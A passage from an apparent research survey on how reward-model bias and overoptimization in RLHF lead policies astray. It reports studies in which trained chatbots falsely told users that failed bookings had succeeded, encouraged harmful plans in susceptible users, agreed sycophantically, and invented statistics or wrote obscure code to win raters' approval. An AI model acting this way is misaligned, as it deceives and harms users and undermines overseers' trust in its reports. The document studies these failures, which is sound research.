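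The three judges for vagueness were the researchers themselves, because the questions required expert knowledge. They had chosen scientific questions because favoring vague answers to them would be a clear flaw. Their judgments may therefore be closer to R* than those of ordinary raters, who might also have chosen the vague answer. The clearest evidence of a gap between reward models and ordinary raters thus comes from jargon and length, where the models' skew differed from the raters' by about 26 points in each case.

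### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with extra training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and labeled the original winner as better than the altered answer. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary examples added for structure and jargon, changed the reward models' preferences.

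Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the reward models' and raters' skews fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 points. Only these two changes in miscalibration had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero. Average scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, barely changed.

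Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. These increases could be chance, but they are in the expected direction, because every new label penalized the feature whether or not raters disliked it. Such labels bring a reward model closer to raters who dislike jargon but further from raters who like lists. To close the gap between R_train and R_human, a developer needs to know what raters prefer, and the new labels contained no new human judgments.

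New labels counteracted the preference for jargon, but this doesn't show where the preference came from. New labels can counteract a preference whether the reward model learned it from its old labels or developed it by generalizing badly.

### Confidence and hedging

None of the pairs so far tested whether a reward model prefers a wrong answer to a correct one. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came closer to testing this by adding numerical confidence ratings to answers. They found that reward models favoured high stated confidence whatever the quality of the answer, and that RLHF made language models state more confidence than their accuracy justified.

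They propose two remedies for use with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The first includes confidence ratings in the reward model's training so that it learns to match stated confidence to quality. The second leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts each score during the policy's training according to how it compares with a running average of past scores. Both remedies made stated confidence match accuracy better while keeping performance comparable to ordinary PPO.

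In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in scoring it above wrong answers by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics test GSM8K, one of the strongest reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

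On this test, the same reward model scored a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one in only 0.7% of cases. This figure is more striking than the loss of accuracy but less informative. As with lists, a very slight bias against hedging could produce it, because nothing else separates the two answers. The loss of accuracy shows a bias strong enough to outweigh correctness.

A reward model's preference for confidence can depend on whether the confidence is justified. Fein and colleagues also attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which statement each reward model preferred. The correlation between the preferred confidence level and whether the reward model had identified the correct answer was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B but almost zero for an older reward model based on DeBERTa.

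Fein and colleagues used answer keys but no human raters, so their results measure R_train − R*, which includes both gaps. Zhou and colleagues found that preference labels disfavored hedges only mildly, but raters who saw the same sentence with and without a hedge might reject the hedged version nearly every time. Testing this would require showing raters the pairs that Fein and colleagues gave to the reward models.

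### Different reward models trained on the same labels

Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test is another way to separate the labels from what a reward model learns from them. For each reward model, they selected the questions on which it scored the correct option highest. They then added a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is", followed by either a wrong option or the correct one. The table shows how often each reward model favoured the suggested answer, averaged over four sets of questions.

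| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The two Skywork-Qwen models are from the same family and have 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. They differed most on the GSM8K questions, where the smaller model favoured the user's wrong answer 59.6% of the time and the larger one 25.2%.

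Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained every standard model in the series, including these two, on the same 26 million selected pairs. Labels alone therefore cannot explain why one of the two favours the wrong suggestion more often than the other. Size is not the only other influence, because Skywork-Llama-8B was trained on the same pairs and is about as large as Skywork-Qwen-8B, but favoured the wrong suggestion on 51.0% of the GSM8K questions.

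The labels may still have contributed to the sycophancy of both reward models. Suppose they taught each model to add one point to any answer that agrees with the user, and the user believes the wrong answer. If the larger model would otherwise score the correct answer two points higher, it still ranks that answer first. If the smaller model would score it only half a point higher, the added point puts the wrong answer first. The smaller model would then look more sycophantic, even though both had learned the same bonus for agreement.

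The second column suggests that the smaller model was less confident in its answers. When the user suggested the correct answer, the smaller model abandoned that answer on 16% of questions, compared with 4% for the larger model. A tendency to agree with the user cannot explain this, because the user was suggesting the model's first choice. The smaller model's scores seem to shift easily with any change to the prompt. The comparison is also imperfect because each model was tested only on questions it had answered correctly, so the two sets of questions differed.

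Even a tendency common to the whole series would be weak evidence about human raters. Liu and colleagues began with about a million pairs. People checked some of the labels, and language models supplied others using the checked examples as a guide. The team then expanded the dataset to tens of millions of pairs using only language models and reward models. If the labels do favor agreement, that preference may have come from these automated judges.

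### Removing a feature from the scores

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct reward models without retraining them. A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, h, and its last layer turns this list into a score. The researchers averaged h over answers with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average over answers without it. Scaled to length one, this difference gives a direction p that represents the feature. They then removed some or all of that direction from each answer:

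h_new = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h measures how strongly the feature is present, and α sets how much of it to remove. They used α = 1 for most features, which removes the entire component along p.

The correction worked well for hedging. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and this loss fell to about zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, stayed at 70.1%. The corrected reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they had answered correctly, but usually preferred hedged ones on questions they had got wrong. They evidently had some information about their own reliability that the bias against hedging had overridden.

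The method failed for sycophancy. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-0.6B accepted a wrong suggestion, from 54.5% to 30.2%. But it also reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion on questions it had got wrong, from 65.9% to 26.2%. AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions on GSM8K more often after the correction. Fein and colleagues conclude that reward models represent harmful agreement much as they represent useful agreement, so removing one direction affects both.

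The contrast helps a developer choose a repair, but it does not identify the source of either bias. A single direction for hedging could come from labels that consistently penalized hedging or from a shortcut that the reward model learned on its own.

### Rewritten answers and optimized answers

The rewritten answers in these studies are fairly ordinary, and each changes a feature that the researchers chose in advance. A policy under optimization pressure may combine several features or find one that nobody thought to test. The size of a preference also matters during training, whereas skew and miscalibration record only its direction. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible policy for a given reward model is

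π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(R_train(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the base policy. Suppose β is 0.5. If a reward model scores the jargon version 0.1 points higher, training multiplies the odds of that version over the plain one by about 1.2. If the difference is 3 points, it multiplies them by about 400. Both cases count equally towards the skew. The result also depends on π₀, because even a large multiplier has little effect on an answer that the base policy almost never gives.

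Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this limitation also applies to tests of repaired reward models. After a developer corrects one bias, the policy may improve, get worse, or start exploiting another feature, as when a length penalty made a policy overconfident. No score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the true reward of every test answer is known, because they may differ only on answers that the new policy produces and the test set lacks.

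Fein and colleagues partly addressed this for length by using reward models to choose among 64 sampled answers to each GSM8K question. Their correction raised the average accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. The reward models selected the answers, but the policy that generated them was unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repair with at least two base policies, under best-of-N or further training, and measuring changes in length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness.

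## Training experiments that remove one source by design

An experimenter who controls a policy's training can rule out one source of error. If the same score produces the labels and defines the truth, the labels cannot be wrong, so any failure must come from the reward model. Using raters' scores directly as the reward leaves no reward model to misgeneralize. Researchers have run both kinds of experiment, and policies failed in both.

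### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from InstructGPT, because they could not afford enough human labels to measure overoptimization precisely. A policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the answer with the higher gold score always won. The researchers made 100,000 labels this way, set aside a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and recorded the policy's proxy and gold scores.

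Here, R_train is the proxy's score, and the gold score serves as both R_human and R*, so the gap R_human − R* is zero by definition. If the gold score falls while the proxy score rises, the cause is what the proxy learned from the labels.

With both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, the average gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table lists some of the answers that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as N grew.

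| N | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Scores on single questions are erratic, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The riddle also shows that a gold score does not measure correctness. The gold model scored "pothole" above "sponge", the riddle's usual answer. A person might call that a rater error, but "pothole" counts as the better answer in this experiment because only the gold score matters.

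### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimization had moved the policy by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the base policy. For best-of-N this divergence depends only on N:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N, where log is the natural logarithm.

The average gold score R then followed one of two curves:

- best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

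R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is zero for the base policy. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants vary with the proxy and must be fitted separately for each method.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N (invented values). With N = 10 answers to choose from, the divergence is 1.40, d is 1.18 and the gold score is 0.83. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to N = 148 and a score of 1. With N = 10,000, d is 2.87 and the score falls to 0.81, slightly below the score for N = 10.

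The curve for reinforcement learning peaks where log d = α/β − 1. With invented values of 0.5 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at a divergence of about 20 instead of 4. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to make it worse. The same divergence can therefore mean different amounts of optimization pressure under the two methods.

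Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

### Why the gold score falls

One might expect the proxy's errors to be like random measurement error. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed, then

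expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, an answer that scores two points above average on the proxy would score one point above average on the gold model. As the policy improved, its gold score would rise less than its proxy score, but it would never fall. Something else must therefore explain the observed fall, as Gao and colleagues point out.

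They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the labels. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the labelled data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

An error confined to the highest-scoring answers is enough to cause the fall. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a toy example. Let x be an answer's rank by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its true reward be proportional to x¹²(1 − x). True reward then rises with the proxy score over the bottom 92% of answers, so the proxy ranks these correctly. Above that point true reward drops, reaching zero at the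 very top. The average true reward under best-of-N is proportional to

N / [(N + 12)(N + 13)].

If the best possible answer has a true reward of 1, this average is 0.19 for N = 1, 0.68 for N = 12, 0.27 for N = 100 and 0.03 for N = 1,000. When N is large, the selected answer almost certainly comes from the small region where the proxy is wrong.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions which best-of-N meets, the average true reward changes direction at most once. Depending on how it relates to the proxy score, true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. A decline is therefore not inevitable, although they call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

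### Larger reward models, more labels and the KL penalty

Optimizing against larger proxies produced higher gold scores, which fell less under further optimization. In Gao and colleagues' fits, β fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, while under reinforcement learning α hardly changed with proxy size.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times did not change the gold score, while using four times as many different labels improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

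The size of the KL penalty did not affect the gold score at any given divergence. The penalty only kept the policy from reaching the worst region, as stopping the training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 series, but recent work finds similar behaviour in newer ones. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from the Qwen3 family. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 labels and used them to select among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score achieved with any number of answers.

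This peak rose roughly linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. The returns diminish quickly, since √(log M) grows by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues derive the square root from a simple model in which the gold scores of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No policy can then gain more than

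σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels reveal nothing about any others. At best, a policy can pick the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the highest of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the labels cannot support any further gain, and continued optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

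The model treats possible answers as unrelated, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize between similar answers. The experiments also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Test scores can also decline when the reward doesn't come from a model trained on preference labels. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports on policies rewarded for meeting written criteria. In a medical run, the score on a separate, harder test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In a scientific run, the test score fell 22 points from its peak.

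*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Because GPT-4 did not produce the labels, a fall in its approval cannot be traced to one source as cleanly as in the gold-model experiments. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern "remarkably consistent" across alignment methods and model sizes.

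### Random mistakes in the labels

The gold model's labels are always consistent, whereas human raters often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, therefore repeated the experiment with a random 25% of the labels reversed to match typical disagreement between people. They used openly available models: a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion trained on human preferences, and proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion.

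Overoptimization occurred under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. When asked for the nearest airport to Seattle, one heavily trained policy named the right airport and then repeated, in varying words, that it was "a major hub" for airlines and "a popular destination for travelers". Coste and colleagues suggest that the reward model had come to score long answers highly regardless of content.

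With noisy labels and a single reward model, a KL penalty of 0.2 was enough to stop the decline, but it also considerably limited the policy's performance. The preferred remedy was to combine the scores of several reward models.

Coste and colleagues report that without label noise, overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-N sampling at the values of N they could run, up to 12,500. Still, when they trained five reward models on the same noise-free labels, changing only the order of the data and the random starting values of the last layer, some of the five led to overoptimization. The one that predicted held-out labels worst did not. Since all five had the same accurate labels, the labels alone cannot explain the difference.

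Khalaf and colleagues later used the same materials to train reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 labels, with and without 25% noise. True reward rose and then fell in some runs without noise. This pattern was stronger with noise and clearer with fewer labels.

Khalaf and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if true reward improves before it declines, which makes the effect of fewer labels harder to interpret. In some runs true reward fell from the start, which they suggest may happen when a larger dataset makes the reward model's errors appear early. These runs don't count as hacking, but they are no better than runs where true reward rose first, so less hacking by this definition doesn't necessarily mean better answers.

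Unlike bias, random noise of this kind does not depend on what the answers are like. If the better answer would always win without noise, it still wins 75% of the time when a random quarter of the labels are reversed. With enough labels, a reward model can still learn which answer is better, although the gap between their scores will be smaller. With few labels, it may learn accidental patterns as preferences. Random noise therefore increases R_train − R_human and does not change R_human − R*.

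Now suppose that raters make the same number of mistakes, but only on pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident, and that such pairs make up 40% of the data. They then prefer the wrong answer in 62.5% of those pairs, and more labels would not correct this, as in the earlier example of exhausted raters. The error is in R_human, so a reward model that learned R_human accurately would reproduce it.

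Neither Coste and colleagues nor Khalaf and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind. Aouad and colleagues also included a noisy condition, in which 33.6% of the labels changed, and the peak gold score still grew with the number of labels in much the same way. But their noise was random too, and fell mostly on pairs with similar gold scores. None of these results shows how a policy would respond to raters who consistently favour confident mistakes.

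### People who judged over-optimized summaries

A gold reward model is only a stand-in for people, but real raters' approval also rose and then fell with more optimization. As described earlier, the raters Stiennon and colleagues hired liked lightly optimized summaries but rejected heavily optimized ones.

Stiennon and colleagues used human raters, so they could not define rater error as zero, but they took unusual care to reduce it. They gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly commented on their work. On a subset of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Moderate optimization also improved the policies. In the main experiments, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on their feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time.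 The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size trained only on written examples.

The later rejection shows that the policy had moved away from what the raters liked. Biased labels alone cannot explain this, because a policy that faithfully served the raters' preferences, even bad ones, would have kept their approval. The gap that opened was R_train − R_human.

However, the summaries that raters rejected were not persuasive. Stiennon and colleagues note that a summarization model's invented facts are fairly easy to spot, and their raters could compare a short summary with the post. The gold-model experiments have a similar limit, because overoptimization by definition lowers the gold model's score. These studies show that reward-model error can ruin a policy's answers, but not that it produces wrong answers that raters would accept.

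### User ratings as the reward

The opposite design trains a policy directly on ratings, without a separate reward model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when developers optimize chatbots for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users, who rated its messages, and the researchers used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

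Language models simulated the users in four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 different starting points in all. These users had weaknesses that a policy could exploit.

| Conversation | What earned good ratings | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical advice |
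| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Getting the user to try it, since the simulated user then enjoyed it | To leave out the negative consequences |
| Asking about politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

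Before training, the policy rarely behaved in these ways, apart from some bad advice in the third setting and a fair amount of agreement in the fourth. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Williams and colleagues got similar results in preliminary experiments with a different training method, so the behaviour does not seem to be specific to one algorithm.

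The booking conversations most closely resemble the problem of persuasive wrong answers. The user could not see the tool's error message, so a false report of success looked the same as a true one. Lang and colleagues had described this situation in theory, with an assistant that hides a failed installation. Reward-model misgeneralization cannot explain the false reports here, because the simulated users themselves rated them highly. They did so because they wanted a ticket and believed they had one, not because they had bad values.

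Not everyone would reward a chatbot for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about personal problems with a mixture of users. Some rated harmful encouragement highly, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others rated sound advice highly, and their descriptions implied that they made their own decisions.

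Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving the rest appropriate advice. Encouraging harmful plans for everyone would have lost far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but a policy that distinguished between them could get good ratings from both groups. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would probably see little wrong, and the trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

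Williams and colleagues built these weaknesses into the simulated users, so the experiment shows what a policy can learn from susceptible people but not how common such people are. They think it plausible that at least a minority of real users would give such ratings, but they acknowledge that the conversations about trying something harmful were unrealistic.

The simulation also excludes reward-model error only if the simulated users count as the raters. A language model playing a user only predicts how people would respond, and a policy may exploit quirks in those predictions that no person shares. This is less of a worry in the booking conversations, because people also tend to be pleased to hear that a booking has succeeded.

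### Why sufficiency does not give shares

Either source can cause failure without the other. Reward models trained on labels that were correct by definition led policies to give worse answers, and policies trained directly on exploitable ratings learned to deceive and flatter. Ordinary RLHF usually has both sources, and these experiments cannot show how much each contributes.

The effects of biased ratings and reward-model error may not add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that either source alone would raise a policy's rate of wrong answers by 15 percentage points, but both together would raise it by only 18 because they often cause the same wrong answers. Each source would look serious in an experiment that isolated it, but a developer who had both problems and completely fixed one would reduce the rate by only 3 points. The two sources could just as well reinforce each other, in which case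 fixing either would help more than the separate experiments suggest.

The experiments also differ too much to compare their results directly. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model to score responses to general instructions, while Williams and colleagues measured lying and harmful advice in conversations designed to elicit them. To estimate how much biased labels and reward-model misgeneralization each contribute, an experimenter would have to run the same task with and without each source, at the same optimization pressure, and count wrong answers using an independent answer key.

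## Training experiments judged by fresh human raters

To show that RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people, researchers need a trained policy, an answer key and raters who had no part in the training. Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) had all three. Their raters approved more wrong answers after RLHF, whereas raters in an earlier study by Stiennon and colleagues rejected heavily optimized summaries. A later re-examination found faults in Wen and colleagues' training that affect what their result can show about the cause.

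### Two tasks and three rewards

One task was reading comprehension on QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Several people with no time limit had established the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options, the right answer and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose between them and argue for its choice.

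The other task was programming, with problems from the APPS dataset. The policy wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and problems had 34 tests on average.

The policies were 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. The researchers fine-tuned them on examples, then trained them with PPO. For reading, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on data from an earlier debate experiment, in which people judged answers and arguments about QuALITY passages. The general one was trained on 38,716 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users, who wrote their own prompts.

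Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated the way people check programs. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judgments of the people who later rated the programs. Two people's judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other, while people's judgments correlated at only 0.49 with actual correctness.

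The raters were 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork for the reading task and 10 engineering and computer science students for the programming task. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues had tried out 45 candidates for reading and 20 for programming and dropped the careless ones, including readers who blindly agreed with the model's arguments, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than typical annotators.

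### More approval without more correct answers

Raters judged outputs for 250 questions per dataset. They rated their confidence that each output was correct on a scale with steps of 25%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
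| General (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, probably about a hundred per comparison.

Correctness hardly changed. For the general reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, gives a fall of 1.8 points.

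These figures are enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let A be the share of all outputs that raters approved, E the share they misjudged and C the share that were correct. Misjudged outputs are either wrong ones that raters approved or right ones that they rejected. A + E therefore counts every approved wrong output twice and every right output once, so

share of outputs that are wrong but approved = (A + E − C)/2.

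With the general reward, the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points, almost the whole rise in approval. If correctness stayed exactly level in the other two cases, this share rose by about 14.4 points in programming, which is the whole rise in approval there. With the task-specific reward, it rose by 10.8 points under the same assumption. That is more than the rise in approval, so those raters must also have approved fewer right answers.

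Error rates rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the increase. Raters did not put in less effort after RLHF. Readers used their full three minutes before and after, while programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with only ten people and a p-value of 0.049.

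### How the outputs misled people

Wen and colleagues read the raters' explanations to find out why they had approved wrong outputs. On the reading task, the policy invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly after. On a question about open-access journals, the RLHF-trained policy supported the wrong option with made-up statistics about economic benefits, and the rater agreed because of the "statement and statistics". Before RLHF, the policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, which raters noticed. Its arguments were more consistent after training, and their logical errors were subtler.

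In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case, a program passed four of the rater's tests and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, which divide a program into named parts. Raters who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

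These changes did not always make the programs better. On one problem, the untrained policy's program passed 58.3% of the full tests, while the trained policy's passed only 26.8%. The rater rejected the first program, whose error was easy to find, and accepted the second.

### A control run trained on correctness

To test whether reinforcement learning had made outputs more persuasive regardless of the reward, Wen and colleagues trained policies on R*, which rewards only correct answers and programs that pass every test. Raters judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell, and approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the original rewards.

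On the reading task, this reward gave the policy no incentive to improve its arguments. The arguments were often unconvincing, and many raters chose "unsure". On the programming task, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched correctness better. Wen and colleagues conclude that the policies had learned to exploit people's weaknesses because of the flaws in R_train.

The control run supports that conclusion, but replacing R_train with R* removes both reward-model error and rater error, so the improvement could come from removing either.

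Rewarding correctness alone can also make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions harder to judge than those it wrote before the training. Removing the reward for persuasion therefore doesn't guarantee answers that people can evaluate.

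### What the training left out

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. Using the general reward model for the reading task, they first reproduced the original pattern, in which the learned reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

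Chandna and colleagues found a likely reason. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it rated about 86% to 88% of questions as unanswerable from the shortened version. This is an estimate, since GPT-4o itself chose the right answer from the full passage in only 92% to 95% of cases.

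The policy's accuracy was about 52% before RLHF and 50% afterwards, and guessing between the two options would give 50%. The failure to improve is unsurprising, because the policy usually did not have the relevant part of the story.

The reward models had even less information, because they received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but none of the passage. They therefore could not check a quotation or compare an answer with the story. Chandna and colleagues argue that the policy then had almost no way to increase its reward except by sounding more plausible.

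They also complain that the paper does not mention these limits. An appendix table does list the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it also leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could easily take both omissions for abbreviation.

The control run complicates this criticism slightly. Training on R* improved accuracy in reading, while training on the original reward models did not. If the control run used the same shortened passages, the policy could still learn something about which option was right, perhaps from the minority of answerable questions or from clues in the wording of the options.

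### The corrected run and its ablation

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, giving both the policy and the reward model the full passages. Llama 2 can handle at most 4,096 tokens, so they switched to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. They also had the policy give its reasoning before its answer and rewrote the prompts. In the reward model's new prompt, they told it to judge whether the answer was correct and explained how to recognize quotations that matched the story exactly.

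The learned reward and accuracy now rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In an appendix, the training curve starts at 36% and ends at 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so some early responses probably contained no usable answer. Incomplete responses did become more common early in training, while the policy was learning the new format. Part of the gain on that curve may come from learning to finish answers.

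An ablation, a run that undoes one change to see what it contributed, helps separate these effects. Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's passages again and withheld the passage from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so with this model and these prompts, the policy needed the passages to become accurate.

The ablation did not bring back the original pattern, in which the learned reward rises while accuracy falls. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues' claim, in their summary, that the missing text entirely explains the pattern. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it, but they did not test the two separately. The ablation also cannot show whether the policy or the reward model needed the text more, because it withheld text from both.

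The pattern's disappearance is also weak evidence that the policy stopped misleading people. Accuracy in the original experiment fell by only about two points, from a level close to chance. A policy could stay at 50% accuracy, or even improve by a point, while its wrong answers became more convincing. Only human raters could detect this, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They argue that a policy must exploit its reward model before it can exploit people. This makes it unlikely that the run that reached 72% would fool raters, but the argument is much weaker for the ablation.

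They also did not retrain the policy with the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming runs. One reading run with full passages took eight high-end GPUs about three days, which was a lot for their academic budget. They expect the task-specific reward to have the same problem, because that reward model was not given the passage either, even when it was trained on the labels.

### The reply

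Chandna and colleagues posted an earlier version on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, with a reply from Wen and colleagues. In the reply, Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as a "model organism", a model that researchers deliberately train under flawed conditions to study a failure. In this view, they intended the reward models to be flawed but did not intend the policy to deceive people. They did not instruct the policy to deceive or train it on deceptive examples, and no reward explicitly favoured deception.

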